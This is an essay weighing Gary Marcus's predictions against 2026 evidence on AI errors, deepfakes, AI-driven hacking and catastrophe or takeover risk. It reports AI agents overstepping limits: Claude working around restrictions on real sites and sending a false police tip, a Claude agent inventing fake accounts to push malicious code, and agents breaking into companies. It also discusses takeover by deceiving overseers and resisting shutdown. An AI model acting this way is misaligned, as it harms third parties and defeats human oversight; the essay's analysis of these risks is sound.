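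Yet the checker also helps the model build the argument. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and the argument has 10,000 steps. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If a checker catches every bad step as it occurs, the model can retry until the step passes, and the whole argument can be sound. Without something like this, long arguments from an imperfect reasoner would almost always contain an error. Readers need the checker too, since nobody would have believed 60,000 unchecked pages.

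So Marcus is right that in mathematics the dependability comes largely from a symbolic tool, but wrong if he means that symbols supply the reasoning. How much this vindicates him depends on the proposal. His 2020 plan had four parts, and Mathlib and Lean fit two of them fairly well, a large store of abstract knowledge and a way to reason over it. The plan also called for explicit internal records of the things in a situation, which nobody built into Claude. If any network with a symbolic tool counts as neurosymbolic, so does a chatbot with a calculator. The label would then cover nearly every leading system, and Marcus could no longer explain their failures by saying they aren't neurosymbolic.

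### The mistaken rebuttal

On the day Alpöge released the proof, a critic on X claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in it. She repeated the claim on 23 November, after the Lean and Mathlib organizations had endorsed the proof, and linked to a paper in which she argued that the code did not prove the hypothesis. She was wrong, because the comparison tools had already confirmed that the theorem in the code was the right one, and the independent checkers had accepted every step.

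Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared her posts. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (2026), writes that Marcus took her side and helped amplify her claims. Singal, who uses Claude daily and has little sympathy with this kind of scepticism, thinks the rebuttal spread because some critics of AI are convinced that companies constantly exaggerate what their models can do. A botched proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been strong evidence for their view.

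The episode is awkward for Marcus because he had praised Lean as the symbolic component that made the result possible. Such a tool is valuable because people don't have to rely on anyone's reputation or on a quick reading of the code. By siding with the rebuttal, he favored one person's reading over the kind of verification he recommends for AI. In his essay of 22 November, he had accepted that Alpöge appeared to have proved the hypothesis and had not hinted at any flaw. There is no known reply or correction from him.

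## Whether the recorded harms come from AI's failures or its abilities

Marcus underestimated AI's future abilities, but his warnings about harm could still be right, because most of them don't depend on how capable AI becomes. By the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to check many of them. Courts had ruled on more than two thousand cases involving invented material, researchers had examined the deepfakes of the 2024 elections one by one, and some security firms had to turn victims away during the previous month.

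One way to sort these harms is to ask how each would change if the AI behind it improved. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot made up, the harm comes from an error, and a more accurate chatbot would cause it less often. When a swindler copies someone's voice, the copy only has to fool one person on the phone, so further improvement makes little difference. Other harms grow as AI becomes more able. For example, a program can be used to rob a company through its computers only if it can find a way into them.

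Harms from AI's errors support Marcus's argument directly, especially if the errors continue while models improve. Misuse of tools that are merely good enough for the purpose fits his argument too, but it would also happen if AI were far more capable than he thinks, so it doesn't settle how capable AI is. Harms that grow with AI's abilities are awkward for him. He can object to them as strongly as anybody, but a reader who accepted his account of LLMs in 2022 or 2024 would not have expected many of them.

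### Errors that people act on

Courts keep the best record of AI errors, because a judge who finds an invented case in a filing usually says so in writing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects these decisions in a public database, which held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally counts only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the total leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

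The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The episode strongly illustrates Marcus's complaint that such systems are often wrong but never sound unsure.

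Later errors got past people whose job is to catch them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in the case of Hannah Payne, whom a jury had convicted of murder, and sent the case back. Charlotin records two fabricated precedents and two misrepresented ones in the case, and lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as responsible. The Supreme Court's sanctions included a six-month ban on appearing before it. A month earlier, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised not to cite made-up cases again and then did, as Scientific American reports in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

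Even so, the problem may have peaked. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because decisions reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 cases in the last days of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the database's total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so late additions have raised the earlier count by about a third. The fourth quarter of 2026 was on course for about 200 cases. Late additions would have to nearly double that to match the third quarter, so some of the decline is likely to be real.

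This is mixed evidence for Marcus's view. If the number keeps falling as models improve, the fixes do seem to be working, at least for lawyers. But access to real cases has not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. In three of Charlotin's cases from the last days of April 2026, the lawyers had used products from established legal publishers.

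In medical research, by contrast, false references have become more common. In 2023, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This tenfold increase came while models became much more accurate, which gives at least one real example for Marcus's claim that total errors can grow while each use gets safer. However, the researchers counted papers rather than harmed patients, and a false reference doesn't always mean a false finding.

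Courts and journals may differ because an opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a citation, whereas most readers of a medical paper never do. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), describes a March 2026 study in which service workers failed to check AI-generated material mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Marcus was right to worry about complacency. But if a lack of checking is the explanation, better checking would remove much of the harm without a new kind of AI.

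#### The tip to the Philadelphia police

A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent can use websites and other software by itself, so its mistakes can take effect without anyone acting on them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

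In one such case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest current type of model. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of these incidents minimal. The police said it was "unacceptable" that detecting and reporting the tip had taken two months.

Marcus described this sort of accident in 2023, when he wrote that the critical variable was power rather than intelligence. Haiku needed only internet access and enough skill to fill in a form, and no person checked the tip before it reached the police. The incident doesn't come purely from the model's weakness, though, because Haiku couldn't have sent the tip without that skill. As companies give agents more to do, more errors are likely to be of this kind.

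### Misuse of tools that are good enough

#### The elections of 2024

In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus expected AI-generated propaganda to influence the 2024 elections. Many people shared that fear, and in January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had predicted that there would be no wave of such propaganda, checked the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

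They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world that year. For each, they judged whether its maker meant to deceive. If so, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

Of the 78 cases, 39 were not deceptive. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want better campaign material. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but imitating any of them without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

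Simpler methods were also far more common. The News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, outnumbered AI-generated fakes seven to one in the American campaign. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

Kapoor and Narayanan think demand limits how far false stories spread. People accept and share false stories that suit what they already believe, and they don't need a well-made fake for that. Making more fakes also doesn't give people more time to look at them.

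The study has limits. The pair were judging their own forecast, and they had to correct an early version that said most of the uses were not deceptive, when the figure was exactly half. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, which suggests that WIRED missed some. A bigger problem is that neither list can include fakes that nobody recognized, and AI-written text is much harder to recognize than a deepfake of a president. A count of known fakes also can't measure their effect on votes. But it can show that the flood of fakes people predicted did not visibly arrive, which is evidence against that prediction.

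PolitiFact reached a similar conclusion in its review after the vote. The best-known deepfake of the campaign was a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to ask New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician said he had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. PolitiFact thought the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Bruce Schneier of Harvard said that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes. But another researcher, Schiff, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

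For a single recording, the difference between the dollar the magician spent and the few hundred that Kapoor and Narayanan estimated hardly matters, since a campaign can afford either. The saving would matter to someone who wanted a thousand different messages for a thousand audiences. That is closer to what Marcus feared, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it in 2024.

So the warning was overstated for 2024, but it may also have been early. By April 2026, The American Prospect (2026) was describing American politics as inundated with deepfakes, and noted that most state laws only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. It is unknown how many voters those deepfakes swayed. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

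#### Slovakia

Marcus also presents Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election as one that a deepfake appears to have influenced. Two days before the vote on 30 September, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before an election, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine.

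Nobody has shown that the recording changed the election result. Smer won by about 22.9% to 18.0%, a lead of nearly 150,000 votes. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people from Šimečka's party straight to Smer, or keep twice that many of Šimečka's voters at home. Smer had led most polls earlier in the year, though exit polls that put Šimečka ahead made it tempting to look for a last-minute cause. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that focusing on the deepfake as decisive distracts from older causes, such as pro-Russian feeling and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. The book should have claimed only that someone tried to influence the election just before the vote.

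#### Voices, faces and bodies

Marcus's warnings about fraud have held up much better. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, collects published reports of attacks in which criminals or spies used AI and grades the evidence for each. All five of its entries for 2023 are frauds that used a copied voice or face, and so are about ten of the 27 for 2024. In one of the 2024 frauds, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. At least four others were failed attempts to impersonate a chief executive, at companies including Ferrari.

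Nobody has a reliable total for voice-clone fraud, because victims often can't tell afterwards whether the frightened relative they heard on the phone was a clone or an actor. The most famous case is uncertain too. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, answered a call and heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice while a man demanded a ransom. The database grades the evidence that AI was involved only as "suspected".

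The figures for sexual deepfakes are worse than almost anyone forecast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and works to get them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. The Center extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and included pictures of people in swimwear, so not all of the three million were pornographic.

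Marcus was plainly right to list sexual deepfakes among AI's harms when they were mostly still images. Their victims suffer whether or not anyone believes the pictures are real. The jump in videos also shows that improvements in the software matter up to a point. Few people could make a convincing video in 2024, but many could a year later, which gave the same kind of abuser a new tool. Once the software can make convincing videos, the number of people with access to it matters more than how good it is.

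### Harms that grow with ability

#### Persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that it is extremely hard, with or without AI, to convince people of false information they disagree with. They were thinking of fake recordings and pictures. Chatbots that argue with one person at a time are different, and there is now strong evidence that they persuade people.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are stronger evidence because people gave real money, whereas someone can tell a researcher they have changed their mind without giving anything up.

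That leaves open whether a chatbot could influence people without their noticing, which Marcus worried about in the book. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They had 3,160 people use a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after one openly persuasive conversation.

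The likely reason is that people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few openings. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still care about a single point, but the experiment suggests that secret steering is a weak way to influence people, at least on a question where they already have an opinion. The influence that does work is open and requires a person to take part in the conversation.

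Neither result fits easily with the view of LLMs as statistical regurgitators. Marcus feared that LLMs would produce lies cheaply and in bulk, but he gave readers much less reason to expect them to beat the best human debaters in one-to-one arguments. Taking that possibility more seriously would have strengthened his case for worrying about propaganda after 2024.

#### The hacks of October 2026

On 25 September 2026, a hacker set a group of AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites and left them to run on their own. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models cost about $5,000 to run, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, attributed the rise in such attacks to the tools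 getting "meaningfully better" in the past year or so, particularly at reading large amounts of code and using other software.

The agents failed at about eleven of every twelve sites. If they had been half as reliable, each break-in would have cost about $100, which would hardly have discouraged anyone. So Marcus is right that criminals can tolerate a tool that often fails. But he told Hendrix that people use these systems for cybercrime because the systems are so bad at getting facts right, and this doesn't describe the agents that broke into Deere. To get in, an agent has to correctly identify the software a company runs and find the weakness in it. It can make many wrong guesses along the way, because each costs a few cents or dollars and the computer immediately shows whether a guess has worked. The same quick feedback helped AI in mathematics.

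*AI Hacking Incidents* records how much of the work AI did in each attack:

| Year | Reported attacks using AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the hacking itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the other cases AI only assisted a person, for example by writing a phishing message or copying a voice. The database grades only about half of its 289 entries as confirmed. It covers published reports, and journalists and security firms were looking much harder for AI in 2026 than in 2024, which partly explains the rise in the totals. Increased attention is a weaker explanation for the growing share of cases in which AI did more than assist, since a reporter in 2024 would have been very interested in an AI that broke into companies by itself.

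The month people in the security industry call "Black October" is harder to interpret, because several things happened at once. On 21 October the security firm Wiz disclosed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Wiz had used AI models to help find the flaws, which had gone unnoticed for about a decade. Several European governments took websites offline as a precaution. Shae Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, reports that the American cybersecurity agency at first had seen no attackers exploiting the flaws, but listed them as under active attack five days later.

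Eight days after the PHP disclosure, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. It was the largest loss of the month, but it offers the weakest evidence about AI. The Atlantic Council found "no public evidence" that the thieves had used AI tools to break in, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said they had used AI to analyse some of the company's source code, cutting months of work to a day. But the campaign also relied on fake job interviews, as Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. It had begun in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, though any fashionable product could have served as the bait.

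Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) says that most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms Reuters asked reported sharp increases in cases, many of them between 30% and 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on one day as in the first half of the year. One American company agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals said they were too busy and asked it to wait. Other firms saw less: Rapid7's cases rose 41% but its severe ones did not, and Sophos and Huntress reported flat numbers.

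These firms compared October with different periods, and they sell the service they said was in demand. Their figures make a real surge very likely but don't show how much of it AI caused. The attack on Deere and the others is better evidence of AI's role, because the investigators knew which models had done the work and what they cost.

Marcus did warn of this. Cyberattacks are among the book's twelve threats, and in 2023 he told the Senate that Auto-GPT, a crude early agent, frightened him. The warning has come true. But his doubts about LLMs gave readers no reason to expect that, two years after the book went on sale, agents would be able to find and exploit weaknesses unsupervised. Casey Newton, who argued in 2024 that a technology good enough to be useful was good enough to do serious damage, gave his readers a better idea of what was coming.

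More capable AI also helps defenders. Wiz found the PHP flaws before any criminal is known to have used them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but has not sped up repairs, though it may eventually install them. If Yang is right, this harm could shrink as AI improves, even though it grew with AI's abilities at first.

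Some incidents show both failure and ability. In Toronto, Christiano described one in which a Claude agent deceived a maintainer of public software. Lake reports that the agent could not solve a test challenge within the rules, and it used fake accounts to press the software's maintainers to accept malicious code. They refused. The agent failed at its task, as Marcus would expect, but it was able to invent several people and argue in their names.

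## Whether doubt about near-term AGI fits with fear of catastrophe

The worst harms Marcus warns about haven't happened, so nobody can count them as Charlotin counts invented court cases. What critics can test is whether his beliefs fit together. The charge that they don't is a short argument:

1. Only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Marcus denies that very capable AI is near.
3. So he should not be warning of catastrophe.

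The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a distant danger can need early preparation. Whether the premises are true depends on what "catastrophe" and "near" mean, and Marcus has been fairly specific about both.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Marcus had played down the danger of extinction in *Rebooting AI* (2019), and in June 2023 he was still calling it "overblown". He explained why in *p(doom)*, an essay he wrote after that year's Senate hearing and named after Silicon Valley slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. He argued that AI would have to kill people everywhere on earth, whereas Covid killed only about one person in a thousand, and he could not construct a realistic scenario for extinction. He added that his failure to imagine one was weak evidence, since plenty of people once failed to imagine aeroplanes.

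Marcus worried more about what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population. If he meant the world's population, 1% is about 80 million people. He thought this chance was "a lot higher" and complained that few people in AI wanted to discuss it.

The letter he had signed that March does not fit these views well. It warned of machines that might one day outsmart and replace people, and drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The six-month pause in training that it requested made more sense for people who feared stronger models than for Marcus, who was more worried about mediocre AI in wide use. The pause would have done nothing about GPT-4, which companies were already building into their products.

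The worst cases in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), which include chaos in electrical grids, accidental war and robots running amok, could happen with machines that are merely faulty or misused. But around the same time, Marcus told Yascha Mounk on the podcast *The Good Fight* that although the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence, superior AI might still seriously threaten humanity once it came.

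### From "vanishingly unlikely" to 3%

In May 2025, on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Marcus argued that a catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are too scattered and resourceful for AI to kill all of them. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%".

He had changed his mind because of Elon Musk. When Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Grok had also been praising Hitler. xAI blamed a few small changes to the system, and Marcus inferred that xAI was controlling its AI by trial and error. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had just begun using Grok.

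Marcus listed conditions that might lead to a disaster, such as one person with influence over governments and the flow of information, a taste for risk, and poor control over an AI. He described the AI as "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)".

The 3% is hard to derive from this story. Marcus put the chance of Musk having a billion robots this decade near zero, and not much higher in the next, and he thought Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination. In 2023 he had doubted extinction because people live in every corner of the earth, and without the robots it is unclear what would reach them all. So although the scenario is a decent argument for expecting a catastrophe, it is a poor one for expecting extinction.

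His figure is still low for the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

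Some people think all estimates of the chance of catastrophe are worthless. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, compares them to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. Marcus had answered this objection in 2023, writing that people can't precisely estimate the chance of a biological catastrophe either, but they take precautions against one. He quoted Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who studies these estimates, as saying that a rough figure is useful because the higher the risk, the more people should be willing to give up to reduce it. Marcus's own positions follow this rule. He wants licences, audits and a treaty, but he thought the risk neither high nor imminent enough to justify bombing data centres, an idea he associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

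### Disasters that need no AGI

One plausible exception would refute the premise that only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and Marcus has described several over the years.

| Route to disaster | What the AI must be able to do | If AI is weaker than its makers promise |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or grid operators rely on a faulty system | Seem good enough for someone to put it in charge | More dangerous |
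| Criminals black out a country, which blames the wrong enemy | Break into computers | Less dangerous |
| One person or company gains too much power | Reach many people and serve its owner | Little change |
| The AI boom collapses and takes banks with it | Nothing in particular | More dangerous |
| An AI takes over | Plan, deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown | Much less dangerous |

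#### Faulty systems in charge

Marcus's main example is war. According to his account in early 2026, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that attack with no person in the loop, and the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus calls that contract weak and full of loopholes, and he thinks LLMs are far too unreliable for such work. Zuckerman (2025) reports a talk in which Marcus said that LLMs are terrible at new situations with too little information, which describes most wars. He joked that China was welcome to plan an invasion of Taiwan with them. This fits his warning, because a bad military adviser mostly endangers the side that trusts it.

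Even a small error rate could lead to catastrophe. Suppose an early-warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous radar signals a year and is 99.9% accurate, so that it wrongly reports a nuclear attack once a year on average. If the yearly chance of a real attack is one in a thousand, any given alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than true. Officers who caught 99% of the false alarms would miss about one a century. A government that let the system launch missiles by itself would probably start a war within a few years.

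Chatbots' mistakes do more harm as more people use them, but here one user is enough. A more accurate system would help only if nobody treated the improvement as a reason to remove the officers.

#### Crime that escalates

In the *p(doom)* essay, criminals bet that the stock market will fall and then use AI to shut down the American power grid and the internet. People make all the mistakes that follow, as the United States wrongly blames Russia and the conflict grows into a war.

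When Marcus wrote this in 2023, no AI could break into a company's computers unaided. The agents that got into about 100 companies in the autumn of 2026 make the first step easier to believe. But a power grid is a much harder target than a company website, and governments would have many chances to find out who was responsible. That October, Moriarty reports, Marcus argued that letting AI companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable. This route gets more dangerous as AI gets better at hacking, so his doubts about LLMs are a reason to worry less about it.

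#### Power and money

Marcus's fear of concentrated power also depends little on how capable the AI is, and in his view disappointing technology makes the danger worse. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Generative AI's Most Prominent Skeptic Doubles Down*, a news agency report from May 2025, quotes his prediction that companies whose AI earns too little will turn to surveillance. They hold a great deal of private data and could sell it "as a consolation prize".

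The same is true of a financial crash. At the December 2026 technology summit in Dubai where he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027, Marcus also called AI companies' valuations unsustainable, Haberler reports. In an interview from the same event, Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام فرصة لإعادة ضبط بوصلة الاستثمارات* (2026), he said the bubble had already begun to burst and could do more damage than the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. He said that companies are all building nearly the same product, so they fight price wars while their running costs stay high. He warned that banks and pension funds could lose heavily and that a recession might follow, and he advised governments not to invest so much that a collapse would become a national problem.

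Marcus expects a recession because of his doubts about AI, so he does not contradict himself on this subject. However, a recession is not a catastrophe in his own sense of the word.

#### What the doubt about AGI changes

The arithmetic of the charge is simple enough to write down:

chance of catastrophe = (chance of AGI soon × chance of catastrophe if it comes) + (chance of no AGI soon × chance of catastrophe anyway).

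Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives soon and 4% if it doesn't. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving soon gets a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12%. Someone who gives it a 5% chance gets 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 4.8%. Doubt about AGI cuts the total by more than half, and nearly four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the case where AGI doesn't arrive soon. So a sceptic can consistently fear a catastrophe, but if he otherwise shares Christiano's fears, he should fear it less than Christiano does. Marcus does fear it less.

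### Takeover, and the book that says everyone dies

The premise that catastrophe requires very capable AI is much closer to the truth for a takeover, because a system would have to be very capable to defeat every attempt to switch it off. Marcus accepts this. In a list of objections to short AGI forecasts from the summer of 2025, he said that the whole discussion of AGI risk becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists.

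Marcus took a position on AI takeover that autumn, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus wrote that the truth was somewhere in between and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

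Marcus's full review appeared in the *Times Literary Supplement*, and Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody knows how to make advanced AI behave as people want, that superintelligence "might come relatively soon", and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. These are large concessions for someone known for doubting AI's abilities. He rejected the claims that any AI smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them and that people could do nothing to stop it.

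Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies that the book's argument doesn't depend on malice. People wipe out animals they have nothing against because the animals live where someone wants to build, and a powerful AI with some other goal might treat people the same way. Mowshowitz also thinks Marcus has already conceded enough about whether people could win such a fight. If a superintelligence would have a large chance of winning, that is reason not to build one, even if it isn't certain to win.

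Marcus also objected to the book's story of how an AI might take over, because it depends on many unlikely events. Five independent events that each have an even chance will all happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story prepares several options and expects some to fail. If it had three independent attempts at each of the five steps, it would succeed at a given step 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) and at all five about 51% of the time.

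This reply is weakest in assuming that the attempts are independent. A failed attempt can alert people, who might then make every later attempt harder, and Marcus expects them to fight back. An attempt that fails unnoticed does not set the AI back. The estimate therefore depends on how well people monitor AI systems, and the monitoring was what alarmed Marcus most when OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026.

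### How far off is "not near"?

Marcus denies that AGI is near, but he has never put it very far away. In *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a talk that the software-testing company Antithesis put online, he says the remaining breakthroughs will take at least a decade. They include better models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to work out structured descriptions from raw data. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that even if there are 10 to 20 years left, "it's not a lot".

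In Dubai, Marcus supported his caution with two older forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI might replace radiologists within five years, which didn't happen, and self-driving cars have spread more slowly than people expected. Likewise, Marcus expects mass job losses in the long run but not in the next few years. These examples are good evidence about how long it takes a technology to replace workers. They are less useful for predicting a takeover or an attack, because hospitals and road regulators can slow a technology down, but hackers don't need anyone's approval to use it.

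Some of his objections to short forecasts have also held up better than others. In the summer of 2025 he listed AI's failings, including those in counting letters, reasoning and coping with the unfamiliar, and called it laughable to expect solutions within three years. He saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except at menial work. Since then AI has solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so by his own test discussion of AGI risk has become relevant in at least one science. He can still answer that most sciences have no automatic way to check results.

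The word "capable" is also a problem for both sides, because a system can become dangerous well before it has all the abilities that make up AGI. On 31 August 2026, in a television interview by Brangham and Norris, Marcus said that AI systems were clearly "getting stronger and more powerful", partly because companies now make them repeat a task until they get it right. But he said they were "fundamentally not actually that smart", because telling them not to steal passwords doesn't make them understand the instruction. Such an agent could do serious damage even if it couldn't pass his test for AGI.

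Ten days after the interview, Marcus applied the same distinction to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose warning that AI could end humanity had spread far beyond the industry. Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about timing and exaggerated what AI would soon do, but he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the laboratories disconcerting "(and plausible)". According to Marshall, he also complained that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they expect it to begin. The complaint is fair when someone predicts a plague without knowing any biology, but Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and his own story about the power grid requires expertise in military escalation.

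### Three remaining strains

#### Is there a hurry if AGI is far off?

If AGI is ten or twenty years away, a government might reasonably deal with nearer problems first. Marcus replies, as he also did to Casey Newton, that a global treaty might take a decade to negotiate. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 20 years from now, and a treaty takes exactly 10 years. If governments start today, they finish in time. Each year of delay adds ten percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives first.

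This reply supports institutions better than it supports technical rules. Marcus expects AGI to need a different design from today's LLMs, so limits on training LLMs might not apply to it. But governments could use inspectors, accident reports and channels between rival states whatever the design is. His urgency about current harms doesn't depend on this reply, because people are already suffering them. Of his proposals, the reply gives the least support to the six-month pause of 2023, which would have added a little time before a danger he thought was many years away.

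#### Does calling AI overhyped weaken support for rules?

*'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a Washington assembly in September 2026 urged a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control", while President Trump dismissed such fears as a "hoax". Marshall saw a similar dismissal on the left, where many critics assumed that Coxon's warning was more industry sales talk. Marcus has spent years telling people not to believe AI companies' claims, and some of them may have learned to disbelieve the warnings too.

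In an essay on "doomers", people who think AI will probably destroy humanity, Marcus argues that their forecasts gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that LLMs were vital to national survival. He suspects that this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was so determined to have LLMs. He also fears that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore a true one when AGI does arrive.

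The point about false alarms is sensible, but his account of the Pentagon is a guess. Armed forces have long wanted autonomous weapons, and the companies were advertising their products on their own. Loud warnings have also had some effect. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development (Fortune, 2026). The 2023 pause letter had no comparable support from inside the companies.

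The kind of law Marcus wants provides a better defence of his position. A regulator modelled on the FDA would check both whether a product works and whether it is safe, so an overhyped product needs more scrutiny. He could therefore tell his audience in Dubai that AGI would not come in 2027 and ask for drug-style rules without contradicting himself. His scepticism does, however, give people less reason to support a ban on superintelligence. A voter who believes him that superintelligence is at least ten years off might well put the question aside, so he needs to keep repeating that ten years is a short time.

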